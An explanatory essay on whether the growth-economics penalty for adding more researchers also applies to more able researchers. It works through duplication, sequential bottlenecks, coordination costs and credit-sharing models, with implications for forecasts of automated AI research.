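# Do parallelization penalties apply to smarter researchers as they do to more researchers?

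## What the penalty on extra researchers is, and where researcher quality enters

In the economics of growth, the parallelization penalty, also called "stepping on toes", is the shortfall when doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles the pace of progress. It arises because some of the added effort produces nothing new, as when two laboratories race to the same discovery or one team sits idle until another finishes. Many models of long-run growth, and most recent forecasts of AI research, include a number for this penalty. The usual argument for that number is about adding researchers. Whether the same penalty applies when researchers become more able is a different question, and modellers often answer it without argument, by where they put the variable for researcher ability in an equation.

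### The equation

Factories don't have this problem, at least not in the same way. Trammell (2026) contrasts ordinary production with research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If you double all the labour, machines and land that go into making ordinary goods, you can at least do the same thing twice and get twice the output. If you double everything that goes into research, the two teams might do the same work, and the duplicate would be mostly worthless because a second copy of a blueprint adds nothing to the first. Economists call ideas "nonrival" because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. So extra researchers help only as far as people can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time, and combine the results.

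Economists write this down in an idea production function, an equation that gives the pace of discovery from research effort and the existing level of technology:

pace of technology = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- **The pace of technology** is how much the level of technology rises in a given time, say a year.
- **The constant** is a fixed number that makes the units come out right.
- **L** is the number of researchers working at once.
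- **A** is the level of technology already reached.
- **λ** (lambda) expresses the parallelization penalty. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and twice the researchers give twice the pace. At λ = 0.6, twice the researchers give about 1.5 times the pace.
- **β** (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When β is above zero, each further 1% improvement takes more research than the last 1% did.

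A model with λ and β both above zero is a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. Papers write the same equation in different ways. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, uses φ for the whole exponent on A, so β is 1 minus φ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides both sides by A, which puts the percentage growth rate on the left and leaves A^(−β) on the right.

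People easily confuse λ and β because both reduce the returns to research. λ describes how the progress made by a large group differs from that made by a small group working at the same time on the same stock of unsolved problems, while β describes how the same group's progress differs between an early date and a late one. If a field doubles its staff over twenty years and progress barely speeds up, either could be the cause, and we can't tell which from the historical record alone. To hold the effect of β roughly constant, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and measuring how progress scales with their number.

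The standard reason for setting λ below one is duplication. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, allows for it because twice as many people looking for ideas at one time may make fewer than twice as many *unique* discoveries. The 2004 chapter makes the same argument, introduced with the words "one imagines". This appeal to plausibility is probably sound, but it leaves the size of λ open. Estimates vary a great deal, and the examples below use 0.6 only to illustrate the arithmetic. In practice λ also absorbs other problems that arise when many people work in parallel, such as waiting and coordination. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, call it "a potential parallelization penalty".

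### Two places to put quality

The equation so far doesn't account for how good the researchers are. Let q be the quality of a typical researcher, measured for now by how much they would achieve in a given time working alone, with q = 1 for today's average researcher. A researcher with q = 10 would get ten times as far in a month of working alone as one with q = 1.

There are two natural places for q:

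quality inside the exponent: pace = constant × (q·L)^λ × A^(1−β)

quality outside the exponent: pace = constant × q × L^λ × A^(1−β)

If researcher quality is inside the exponent, a tenfold gain in each researcher's solo output is discounted as much as a tenfold gain in the number of researchers. At λ = 0.6, either gain multiplies progress by about 4. If quality is outside the exponent, only the gain in numbers is discounted, so a tenfold gain in solo output multiplies progress by 10.

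| | Quality inside | Quality outside |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the researchers | 4.0 times the pace | 4.0 times the pace |
| Ten times the solo output | 4.0 times the pace | 10 times the pace |
| Average researchers needed to match one with ten times the solo output | 10 | about 46 |

The 46 is the number of average researchers it takes to get ten times the pace when the penalty applies to numbers. That number raised to the power 0.6 must equal 10, so it is 10^(1/0.6), or about 46. A larger penalty on numbers makes the able researcher look better by comparison. At λ = 0.4, the same calculation gives about 316.

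A more general version, q^θ × L^λ, gives quality its own exponent θ (theta). The inside version is the case where θ equals λ, and the outside version is the case where θ equals 1. The true value of θ could lie between λ and 1 or outside that range.

Jones applies the penalty to researchers' quality as well as their number. In the 2002 paper, world research effort is the number of researchers in each country weighted by their human capital (roughly, the skill that schooling gives them), and Jones raises that weighted total to the power λ. But the reason given for λ, that researchers duplicate each other's work, concerns how many people are looking for ideas at once. It doesn't by itself explain why a better-educated researcher should incur the same penalty as an additional one.

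### The trap of units

There is a way to make the whole question disappear, and it is easy to do by accident.

Suppose someone measures a researcher's quality as a headcount equivalent, meaning the number of average researchers who would speed up progress as much as that researcher does. If everyone in a laboratory is worth ten average researchers in this sense, the laboratory by definition progresses as fast as one with ten times as many average researchers, which is 4.0 times the pace of an average laboratory of the same size. The exponent therefore applies to quality as well as to headcount. This follows from the choice of unit alone, and would hold even if able researchers never duplicated any work.

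If quality belongs outside the exponent, the researcher in the last row of the table has ten times the solo output and a headcount equivalent of 46. Using 10 in the formula with quality outside the exponent raises the pace tenfold, and so does using 46 in the formula with quality inside it, because 46^0.6 is about 10. Two forecasters could therefore use different formulas, appear to disagree about whether smart researchers suffer the penalty, and make the same prediction. They could also both say "ten times better" but make very different predictions because they mean different units.

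Jones gives a related warning in the 2004 chapter. Economists sometimes rewrite total human capital as skill per person times the number of people, and then seem to find extra returns to scale that weren't there before. A change of variables can't create returns to scale, so Jones advises looking at total quantities and avoiding "per worker" variables. This advice is sound if research depends only on the total, so that a thousand people of quality ten are interchangeable with ten thousand of quality one, but that assumption is in dispute here.

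The question becomes empirical again when someone measures quality independently of its effect on the group's progress. Solo output is one such measure, but it is hard to pin down because it has to be in the same units as the progress on the left of the equation. Someone who writes ten times as many papers has ten times the solo output only if the papers move the field ten times as far. Another option is a score on an external test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) takes AI capability from an outside index, the ECI, and examines how much research effort one more point is worth. Under that model, Anthropic would reach self-sustaining acceleration if moving from its Claude Opus 4.7 model to Opus 4.8 raised research productivity by 15%. A rough calculation from two years of AI progress suggests that the actual returns fall short of this. The value of an index point in research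 effort could have turned out high or low, whereas a headcount equivalent already expresses quality as an amount of research effort, which leaves no conversion rate to estimate.

A better researcher may have no headcount equivalent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that if research effort is a single total, some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible. The objection applies whether q is inside or outside the exponent, since moving it outside only raises the number of students equivalent to Radford from 10 to 46. If the students can't do certain research steps at all, no finite number is right, and a single q can't describe the difference between them and Radford. The simplification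 is probably tolerable for modest differences in ability, since people a little below the best can usually do most of the same tasks, only worse or more slowly.

### One able researcher, or a whole population of them

"Do smarter researchers suffer the penalty?" can mean two things.

The question can mean whether the penalty applies to a researcher working alone. It doesn't, because there is nobody else to duplicate or wait for. If q is solo output, a lone researcher with q = 10 by definition makes ten times the progress of a lone average one. The inside version with L = 1 gives 4.0 times instead. So when quality is measured in solo output, the inside version can't be right for a single person, and is at best an approximation that works for large groups.

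The question can also mean whether a large field would move ten times as fast if everyone in it became ten times as productive when working alone. That question is open. The inside version holds only if able people in a crowd get in each other's way more than average people do, by enough to turn a tenfold gain into a fourfold one. That could happen if they all rushed to work on the same obvious ideas. Trammell raises a similar concern about AI, suggesting that copies of a model would share the same biases even if each were as smart as Einstein, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. But the slowdown in that example comes from the researchers being alike, and more able researchers need not be more alike.

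Real laboratories fall between these two cases, with a few very able researchers among many average ones. Under the inside version, replacing one of a thousand average researchers with someone of ten times the solo output raises total effort from 1,000 to 1,009 and the pace by about 0.5%, as much as nine extra average hires would add. The outside version needs a rule for averaging unequal people. With a simple mean, average quality and the pace both rise by 0.9%, as much as about fifteen extra hires would add. A simple mean also leaves out anything the very able researcher does by setting the direction for everyone else. The figure of 46 applies only when comparing one able researcher working alone with a team of average ones, or when all thousand are replaced at once. Evidence about individual very able researchers therefore can't be applied directly to a population in which everyone is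 that able.

### Why the distinction matters for AI

In AI, the choice between more researchers and better ones is close to literal, because a developer can use the same technical progress to get either. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a speculative estimate that ten times as much of it might yield three times as many AI copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals (the 100th best engineer, say, instead of the 2,000th). At λ = 0.6, the extra copies alone would raise the pace of research about 1.9 times. The effect of the higher rank depends on how much it raises solo output and whether the exponent λ applies to that gain. If solo output tripled, to pick an illustrative number, this would multiply the pace by another 1.9 if the exponent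 applies and by 3 if it doesn't.

Some models don't allow the penalty to differ between smarter researchers and more researchers. Whitfill and Wu treat better algorithms as a larger number of copies, and they list the lack of a quality distinction as a simplifying assumption. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which acts like a larger population of AI researchers, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. But λ applies to the combined research effort, so it discounts both kinds of gains.

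The gap grows once AI systems improve their own successors. Suppose the number of AI researchers stays fixed and their solo output rises in proportion to the technology level A. If quality is inside the exponent, the growth rate of technology varies as A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. If quality is outside, the growth rate varies as A^(1−β), so progress accelerates whenever β is below 1. At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, growth slows if quality is inside the exponent and accelerates in a runaway if it is outside.

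## What causes the penalty, and which causes a more able researcher escapes

Where quality belongs in the equation depends on why doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, which the algebra doesn't explain. There are at least four reasons: researchers repeat each other's discoveries, some steps have to wait for others, coordinating a larger group takes time, and a growing field tends to hire people less able than the ones it already has. More able researchers avoid some of these problems but not others.

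How much of the penalty a more able researcher escapes also depends on what makes them more able. Ability here means solo output, which a researcher can double by finishing twice as many projects, working on projects worth twice as much, or succeeding at hard problems twice as often. These are equivalent when the researcher works alone, but not when many others are working too.

### Duplicated discoveries

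Suppose a field has 100 open ideas, all equally valuable, and 50 researchers. Each researcher picks one idea at random, without knowing what anyone else has picked, and finishes it within the year. The chance that all 50 miss a given idea is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the field finds 39.5 distinct ideas on average. The other ten or so projects are repeats. The table gives the same calculation for several ways of improving on this result.

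| | Distinct ideas found | Total value, if an ordinary idea is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 researchers, one idea each | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| 100 researchers, one idea each | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| 50 researchers, two different ideas each | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| 50 researchers, one idea each, every idea worth twice as much | 39.5 | 79.0 |
| One researcher, 100 different ideas | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of 0.68 over this range. Doubling the number of ideas each researcher finishes has almost the same effect. It yields 0.2 more ideas because no researcher picks the same idea twice. So if "smarter" means "gets through more projects", duplication penalizes smarter researchers nearly as much as extra ones, and putting quality inside the exponent is about right.

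If "smarter" means that each finished idea is worth twice as much, the field still finds 39.5 distinct ideas and wastes as much work on repeats as before. The total value of those ideas doubles, so in this case quality belongs outside the exponent.

The lone researcher in the last row repeats nothing, because a single person who does all the work always knows what is already done.

Succeeding more often has much the same effect as finishing more projects. If ten researchers attack the same hard problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. With twenty such researchers it is 88%, and with ten researchers who each have a 20% chance it is 89%. Doubling each researcher's chance of success therefore raises the group's chance by only a little more than a third, because the extra successes often come on a problem that somebody else has solved anyway.

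Faster researchers escape the penalty only if results also come out faster. The third row of the table assumes that researchers choose both of their ideas before they hear about anyone's results. Suppose instead that they finish the first idea in six months, publish it, and then choose the second from what is left. They find 39.5 ideas in the first half of the year and about 34 in the second, for a total of roughly 74. They have done two years of research at the old pace in one year, so their pace has fully doubled. The total is below 79 because the field is running out of ideas, which the growth equation counts under β. If results still take a year to appear, the faster researchers must choose both ideas without knowing what others have found, and the total falls back to 63.6.

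More able researchers may also be able to work on problems that average researchers can't, which gives them more problems to choose from. If the 50 researchers had 200 ideas within reach instead of 100, they would find 44.3 distinct ones, 12% more, without anyone working faster. It is hard to know by reasoning alone how often ability widens the choice this way, and how often it just gets everyone to the same few problems faster.

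### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The problem is that there isn't yet enough for the extra engineers to do, not that they duplicate each other's work.

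Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, described this problem in computing when he argued against the trend toward joining many processors together. About 40% of the instructions computers executed moved and organized data, and this work apparently had to be done in sequence. Even if engineers halved it, it would limit the whole machine to between five and seven times the sequential processing rate. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

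The argument later became a formula known as Amdahl's law. If a single worker spends a share s of the time on steps that must happen in sequence, and a share p on work that others could do at the same time, then N workers finish the job faster by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

Suppose one tenth of a research project is sequential and the rest can be divided evenly among workers. Ten average workers then finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.09) = 5.3 times as fast as one. A single worker who does every step ten times as fast finishes it 10 times as fast. A hundred average workers reach only 9.2 times the original speed, and no number of them reaches 10, so they can't match the one fast worker. Ten of these fast workers together reach 53 times the original speed, which is ten times the speedup from ten average workers, because the penalty applies only to the number of workers and not to how fast each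 one works.

In the example, the implied λ also falls from 0.72 between one and ten workers to 0.24 between ten and a hundred, so a single λ is only a local approximation.

Greater ability may not speed up every step. Suppose the sequential tenth of the project is spent waiting for a cell culture to grow or a computer to finish a calculation. A worker who thinks ten times as fast still waits just as long and speeds up only the other nine tenths. The speedup is again 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3, the same as for ten average workers. A more able researcher therefore escapes this cause only when the bottleneck is thinking rather than a process in the outside world.

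Even then, an able researcher might have to wait for fewer experiments. If a project takes ten experiments of a month each, and each result determines which experiment to do next, a researcher with better research taste (skill in choosing, designing and interpreting experiments) might reach the answer in five. The project would then take half as long, even though each experiment would still take a month.

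Extra people can also shorten the same project, but they have to start follow-up experiments before knowing which ones are needed. If each experiment has two possible results and each result calls for a different follow-up, a team can run the first experiment and both possible follow-ups in the same month. The team then goes twice as fast by running three experiments at once. Compressing all ten months into one would take 1,023 simultaneous experiments, nearly all of which would turn out to be unnecessary. In many projects this would be impossible because nobody can list the possible results in advance.

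Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that Amdahl's formula makes parallel work look worse than it is. His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics and engineering calculations on a machine with 1,024 processors and got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Amdahl's formula holds the size of the problem fixed, but people with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid. The parallel part grows with the problem, and the sequential part mostly doesn't. If a ten-worker team spends a tenth of its time on sequential steps, by Gustafson's method it does 9.1 times as much work as one person could in that time, well above the 5.3 from Amdahl's formula.

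This is a good objection, and it also applies to research. A field that doubles in size can start more projects instead of trying to finish the same one sooner. How much that helps depends on how far each discovery builds on the last. Gustafson's arithmetic is closer to the truth for a field with many separate lines of work, because sequential steps slow it down little. Amdahl's is closer when next year's experiments depend on this year's results, because starting more projects doesn't get anyone to the later results sooner. Greater ability helps in both cases if it speeds up every step.

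Amdahl also compared one better processor with two ordinary ones. By a rule of thumb of the time, doubling the hardware in a single processor should quadruple its performance. Two processors sharing memory would take about 2.2 times the hardware and deliver about 1.8 times the performance. Amdahl admitted that it was hard to know how to use the extra hardware in a single machine. Similarly, an able researcher may be worth far more than several average ones, but the average ones may still be cheaper or easier to get.

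### Coordination

A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Ten people make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of possible conversations. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, used this count to explain why large software projects run late. It is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The rest of the reasoning is that experienced staff have to stop work to teach the newcomers, and someone has to divide the job up again.

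Making the existing ten people more able adds no pairs and needs no new division of the work. But even a brilliant new hire has to learn how the project works from somebody who would otherwise be working on it.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much of the penalty greater ability avoids. Suppose each colleague takes up 2% of a researcher's working week in meetings, messages and reading. In a team of ten, each person loses 18% of the week, and the team produces as much as 8.2 people working without interruption. In a team of twenty, each person loses 38%, and the team produces as much as 12.4 such people, or 1.5 times the output of the team of ten. Beyond about 26 people, each new member reduces the total. If the original ten instead double their solo output and still lose 18% of the week, the team produces as much as 16.4 of the original researchers working without interruption, twice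 its earlier output.

But meetings might take longer, because people who produce twice as many results give their colleagues twice as much to keep up with. If they are no faster at reading and explaining, keeping up with each colleague now takes 4% of the week, and the team produces 12.8, hardly more than if it had hired ten more average people. The team gets the full benefit of greater ability only if that ability extends to communication. It plausibly does to some extent, since a person who understands a field well usually needs less explained, but an excellent experimenter can still be slow to read other people's work.

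Brooks considered using a small team of excellent people as a remedy. One study of experienced programmers had found that the best were about ten times as productive as the worst. Brooks applied the idea to OS/360, which took roughly 5,000 person-years. He generously assumed a team of ten, each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, with another sevenfold gain because so small a team spends little time communicating. Despite its much higher output per person, this team would still need about ten years, finishing later than the larger team, and by then the product might be obsolete.

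Brooks favoured a compromise called the "surgical team", which Harlan Mills had proposed. One very able programmer designs and writes the program, as a surgeon does the cutting, while about nine others speed up that work by testing, building tools, keeping records and checking ideas. A project of 200 people then has only 20 designers whose work has to agree, which makes 190 pairs instead of the 19,900 there would be among 200 equal designers. The most able people do the work where disagreement would do the most harm, and the rest do work that needs little discussion.

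In another of Brooks's examples, ten good system architects offered to write the specifications for OS/360 in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager of a group of 150 offered to do it on time. Brooks gave the job to the 150, who finished three months late anyway, and he thought the result added a year to debugging. The example supports ability over numbers, but it is one manager's recollection. The ten were also specialists in this kind of work, so the example can't separate the effects of ability, specialization and small group size.

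Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. That would reduce the penalty for adding researchers, and so reduce the advantage of having fewer, better ones.

### Weaker recruits

A growing field may also run short of talent. Suppose a field employs the 100 people best suited to it, with an average solo output of 1, and then hires another 100 whose average is 0.6. The headcount has doubled, but total solo output has risen to only 1.6 times its original level. Measuring research effort by headcount would therefore give a λ of about 0.68, even though nobody had duplicated work, waited for anyone or spent more time in meetings.

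This cause doesn't apply when the same people become more able, for example through training or better tools. It also disappears from λ if effort is measured as the sum of everyone's solo output, because weaker recruits then count for what they contribute. A field that tries to raise its average ability by recruiting faces a similar problem, since very able people are scarce and other employers want them too. But growth doesn't always bring in weaker recruits, because a field that becomes better paid or more fashionable can attract stronger ones than it had before.

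This cause mostly doesn't apply to AI, whether we add more copies or make them more able. The thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. So a λ that economists estimate from human headcounts may understate how much extra copies contribute, to the extent that weaker recruits explain the human estimate.

### When able researchers all want the same idea

So far, ability has at worst suffered about the same penalty as numbers, but it could suffer a larger one. In the 100-ideas example, researchers choose at random, which spreads them out. If some ideas are better than others, and all 50 researchers know which is best but can't see or predict each other's choices, they all work on the same idea. The field then finds one idea instead of 39.5. Unless that idea is worth about 40 ordinary ones, better judgement has slowed the field down, even though it would have helped any of these researchers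 working alone. In the general formula q^θ × L^λ, the exponent on quality, θ, would be below λ and could be negative.

Real researchers notice what others are working on, and they would rather not share the credit. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, modelled scientists who choose projects to maximize their own credit. In the model, each project has an importance and a difficulty, and those who succeed at it divide the credit. The resulting choices are generally worse for the community than the best possible assignment of people to projects.

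When credit is divided equally among those who succeed, the best assignment is at most twice as valuable as what credit-seeking researchers achieve. For n identical researchers, the loss can be as large as a factor of 2 − 1/n. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018) gives the model's equations and main bounds.

An example with ten researchers shows where that number comes from. One project is worth 10, nine others are worth just under 1 each, and everyone always succeeds at whatever they try. If all ten choose the big project, they get a credit of 1 each and the community gets 10. Anyone who left for a smaller project would get slightly less than 1, so nobody leaves. If one researcher did the big project and the other nine each did a different small one, the community would get almost 19, or about 1.9 times as much.

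The limit depends on the rule for sharing credit. Carmon and colleagues also consider a rule that gives everyone who makes a discovery full credit for it, which does nothing to discourage crowding. If one project is worth slightly more than the rest, everybody chooses it, and ten equally capable researchers together achieve roughly a tenth of what they could have. A rule that gives each person 90% of the credit for a shared discovery can fail almost as badly. But if researchers dislike being "scooped" (seeing somebody else succeed at their project), the worst case for identical researchers falls from a factor of 2 to less than 1.5.

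In this model, greater ability makes crowding more wasteful but also gives researchers more reason to avoid it. Suppose one researcher is already working on a project and a second is thinking of joining. If each has a 10% chance of success, the second raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 10% to 19%, nearly doubling it. If each has a 90% chance, the second raises it from 90% to 99%, an improvement of only a tenth. So crowding wastes much more of the effort of able people than of average ones, and λ would fall as ability rose. But the able newcomer can also expect to lose more credit. With equal sharing, a newcomer who joins a rival with a 10% chance loses about 5% of the credit expected from working alone, and one who joins a rival with a 90% chance loses about 45%. Able researchers who know who their rivals are therefore have a strong reason to choose another project.

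Kleinberg and Oren show that even a scattered community could reach the best outcome by deliberately skewing credit, for example by giving some projects more than their importance deserves. A laboratory that can assign people to projects directly has less need of such incentives. The model can't replace the historical record as evidence of how much able scientists duplicate each other's work in practice.

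### Can a varied group beat an able one?

Another argument for the same worry is that very able people may think alike. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, put this as "diversity trumps ability", where diversity means differences in how people approach a problem. Many people have cited the paper in arguments about hiring and democracy, but its result comes from a small simulation.

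The problem is to find a high number on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver is defined by three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. From its starting point, it checks the point 1 step ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 steps, then 11, then 1 again, until none of the three leads to a higher value. In a group, when one solver gets stuck, the next starts from that point, and the group stops when no member can find a higher value.

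Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible solvers with steps of up to 12 by how well they did alone, then compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best solvers averaged 92.56 as a group and the random ones 94.53. With steps of up to 20, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. They attributed this to the best solvers using many of the same steps, so that they tended to get stuck in the same places. In one typical run, working as a group added about 6 points for the ten best, from an average of 87.1 alone to 93.2 together, and about 9 for the random ten, from 85.6 to 94.7.

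If real researchers behaved like this, the penalty for adding researchers would be heavier among the very able. The paper also includes a supporting theorem that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best individuals.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, attacked both parts. The theorem was false as stated, because it needed an extra condition about ties between solutions, and trivial once corrected. It assumes that no solver can always find the best answer alone, that all the solvers together always can, and that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. Given enough draws, the random group contains every type of solver, and the "best" group consists entirely of copies of the top one. The first group then wins almost by assumption. As Thompson points out, ten identical algorithms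 told to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, and ten people probably wouldn't. (Copies of an AI model fall somewhere in between.)

Thompson reproduced the simulation result but disputed that diversity explained it. In Thompson's runs, groups with the greatest possible diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups. They should have done better if diversity were the cause, which suggested that the benefit came from randomness.

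Replies to Thompson showed that part of the original claim holds. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) note that the missing condition is easy to add and that, contrary to Thompson's argument, some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. They also repeated the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 different circles. The random group won 97.6% of the time, averaging 94.82 against 92.53.

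But the result depends on the values on the circle being random. With random values, a set of steps that works well on one circle is no more likely than any other to work well on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring points similar values, a solver that did well on one problem could do well on others like it. Groups of these experts typically beat the more diverse groups.

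That seems much closer to research ability, which is only worth talking about if it carries over from one problem to another. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, is even more sceptical, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

The simulation is also weak evidence here because its solvers differed little in ability. In the typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, a difference of less than 4%, so it isn't surprising that variety mattered more than ability. No solver was comparable to a researcher with ten times the solo output. The simulation also compares two ways of selecting a team from a fixed population, whereas the forecasts depend on what happens when the whole population improves.

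The more modest claim that the best individuals don't always make the best team still holds. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson contrasts a relay team, where the coach should pick the fastest runners, with basketball, where that kind of rule is less convincing. Relay runners' times add up, so it does no harm if they all have the same skill, but basketball players need teammates who are good at different things. Research has some of both. The loss comes from researchers being alike, so greater ability causes it only when people become more able by becoming more alike.

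With ability measured in solo output, the causes compare as follows.

| Cause | Effect of more people | Effect of more able people |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated discoveries | Twice the researchers find 1.6 times as many distinct ideas in the example | Also 1.6 times if they finish twice as many ideas; 2 times if each idea is worth twice as much |
| Steps in sequence | Ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast when a tenth of the work is sequential | 10 times as fast if one worker speeds up every step tenfold; 5.3 times if the sequential tenth is a fixed wait |
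| Coordination | Doubling a team of ten raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190 | No new pairs; the gain is full if people also get better at keeping up with each other |
| Weaker recruits | Average ability falls as the field grows, though not for identical AI copies | No loss if the same people improve; recruiting better people runs into scarcity |
| Crowding onto the best idea | More people compete for the same few projects | Possibly a larger loss than from extra numbers, if able people rank ideas alike and can't see each other's choices |

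## How growth economists count researcher quality, and how large they take the penalty to be

Growth economists rarely model these causes separately. They use a single exponent on research effort to cover all of them, so how they treat researcher quality depends on what they count as effort. Of three well-known papers, one counts people, another counts people weighted by schooling, and the third counts spending divided by wages.

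### Three measures of research effort

Charles Jones introduced the exponent λ in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. An earlier model by Paul Romer had in effect set λ to 1 and β to 0, so a country with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast forever. But US income per person grew at a steady 1.8% a year for about 125 years, as Jones notes in the 2002 paper, even though the share of American workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993 alone. The 1995 equation could fit this history because it let λ fall below 1 and β rise above 0.

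In that equation, research effort is the number of researchers. The equation has no variable for their quality, inside or outside the exponent, so a reader who wants to know what happens when the same researchers improve has to add an assumption.

The 2002 paper does add one. Its human-capital weights fall under λ, which looks like a clear case of quality inside the exponent. But Jones also gives human capital an exponent of its own within the total. With m for that exponent, h for human capital per person, and every researcher equally educated, the effort term is

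(h^m × L)^λ = h^(mλ) × L^λ

If m is 1, quality is inside the exponent. If m is 1/λ, or about 1.67 when λ is 0.6, quality has the same effect as if it were outside. Jones requires only that m not be negative, so the equation is compatible with either answer, and the paper doesn't argue for either.

When Jones turns to the data, he sets m to zero. He assumes that researchers in five rich countries were equally good and that their quality didn't change from 1950 to 1993, reasoning that anyone hired as a researcher already needed a certain level of education. This simplification is reasonable for his purpose, but it could leave out a sizable effect. The average schooling of American adults rose by about four years over the period, and Jones takes each year to add about 7% to a worker's productivity. If researchers had gained as much as everyone else, their productivity would have risen by roughly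 30%. At λ = 0.6, that would have raised the pace of research by 17% with quality inside the exponent and by 30% with quality outside.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb instead count researchers by spending. They divide US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate these equations. If such men earn $100,000 a year on average, a laboratory that spends $10 million a year counts as 100 researchers, whether it employs 100 people at that wage or 20 people at five times that wage.

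This measure weights researchers by pay, so abler people count for more. Pay is closer to a headcount equivalent than to solo output, because an employer who could get the same progress from one star or from five ordinary researchers should be willing to pay the star about five times as much as each of the others, at least in a competitive labour market. The exponent applies to a headcount equivalent by definition, so it also roughly applies to a quality measure based on pay.

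Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, so there is no penalty on the number of researchers, and putting quality inside or outside the exponent gives the same equation. The placement matters only when someone applies a different exponent, such as 0.6, to the same series. Quality then goes inside the exponent without anyone having argued that it should.

The wage adjustment also removes some of the quality it is supposed to count. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) work through the algebra in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. Total spending on researchers is the price of a unit of ability times the number of units. The average wage is the same price times the average ability per person. Dividing total spending by the average wage cancels the price, but it also divides out average ability, which leaves the number of people.

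Suppose 100 researchers have an average ability of 1 and each earns 1. Spending is 100, and dividing it by the average wage gives 100. The field then doubles by hiring weaker recruits, and average ability falls to 0.8. Spending is now 160 and the average wage is 0.8, so the calculation gives 200, although total ability has risen only to 160. If the original 100 instead became twice as able and earned twice as much, the result would still be 100. Bloom and colleagues divide by the wage of male graduates in general, so their series includes gains that researchers make relative to other graduates but not gains that all graduates share.

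### More draws or better draws

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Samuel Kortum, 1997) presents a model in which the quality and number of researchers play different roles. Kortum wanted to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for decades while research employment rose steeply. In the model, researchers draw new techniques at random from a probability distribution, and a technique is useful only if it beats the best one so far. Each improvement therefore takes more draws, on average, than the last.

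A field can improve its best technique by drawing more ideas or by drawing them from a better distribution. Suppose an idea twice as good is four times as rare. The field then needs four times as many total draws to double the value of its best idea, but it needs no extra draws if every idea it draws becomes twice as good. Similarly, ten times as many draws improve the best idea by a factor of 3.2, while making every idea ten times better improves it by a factor of 10. The gap widens when good ideas are rarer. If an idea twice as good is eight times as rare, ten times as many draws improve the best idea by a factor of only 2.2.

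The shortfall in these figures is part of β, even though they resemble quality outside the exponent with λ at 0.5. The draws are independent, and nobody repeats anyone else's work or waits for it. Later draws add less because the record is higher by the time they come, and that would be equally true if one person made all of them in sequence. Over a short period in which the record hardly moves, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, so λ is 1.

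Better draws speed up progress even more at first. If ideas become twice as good while the record stays the same, each draw is four times as likely to beat it. Progress becomes four times as fast, then slows as the record catches up with the new distribution. So if quality means the average value of the ideas a researcher draws, its exponent in this example is 2, higher than in either the inside or the outside version. If quality means solo output, the same researcher has four times the average quality and is worth four average researchers, because λ is 1.

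Reading "a better distribution" as "better researchers" is a natural extension of Kortum's model, though he didn't build it to compare able researchers with average ones. Someone who gets through experiments faster makes more draws, and someone with better research taste draws from a better distribution. A single number for quality can't represent both speed and taste without a rule for converting one into the other.

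### Why long-run data don't reveal λ

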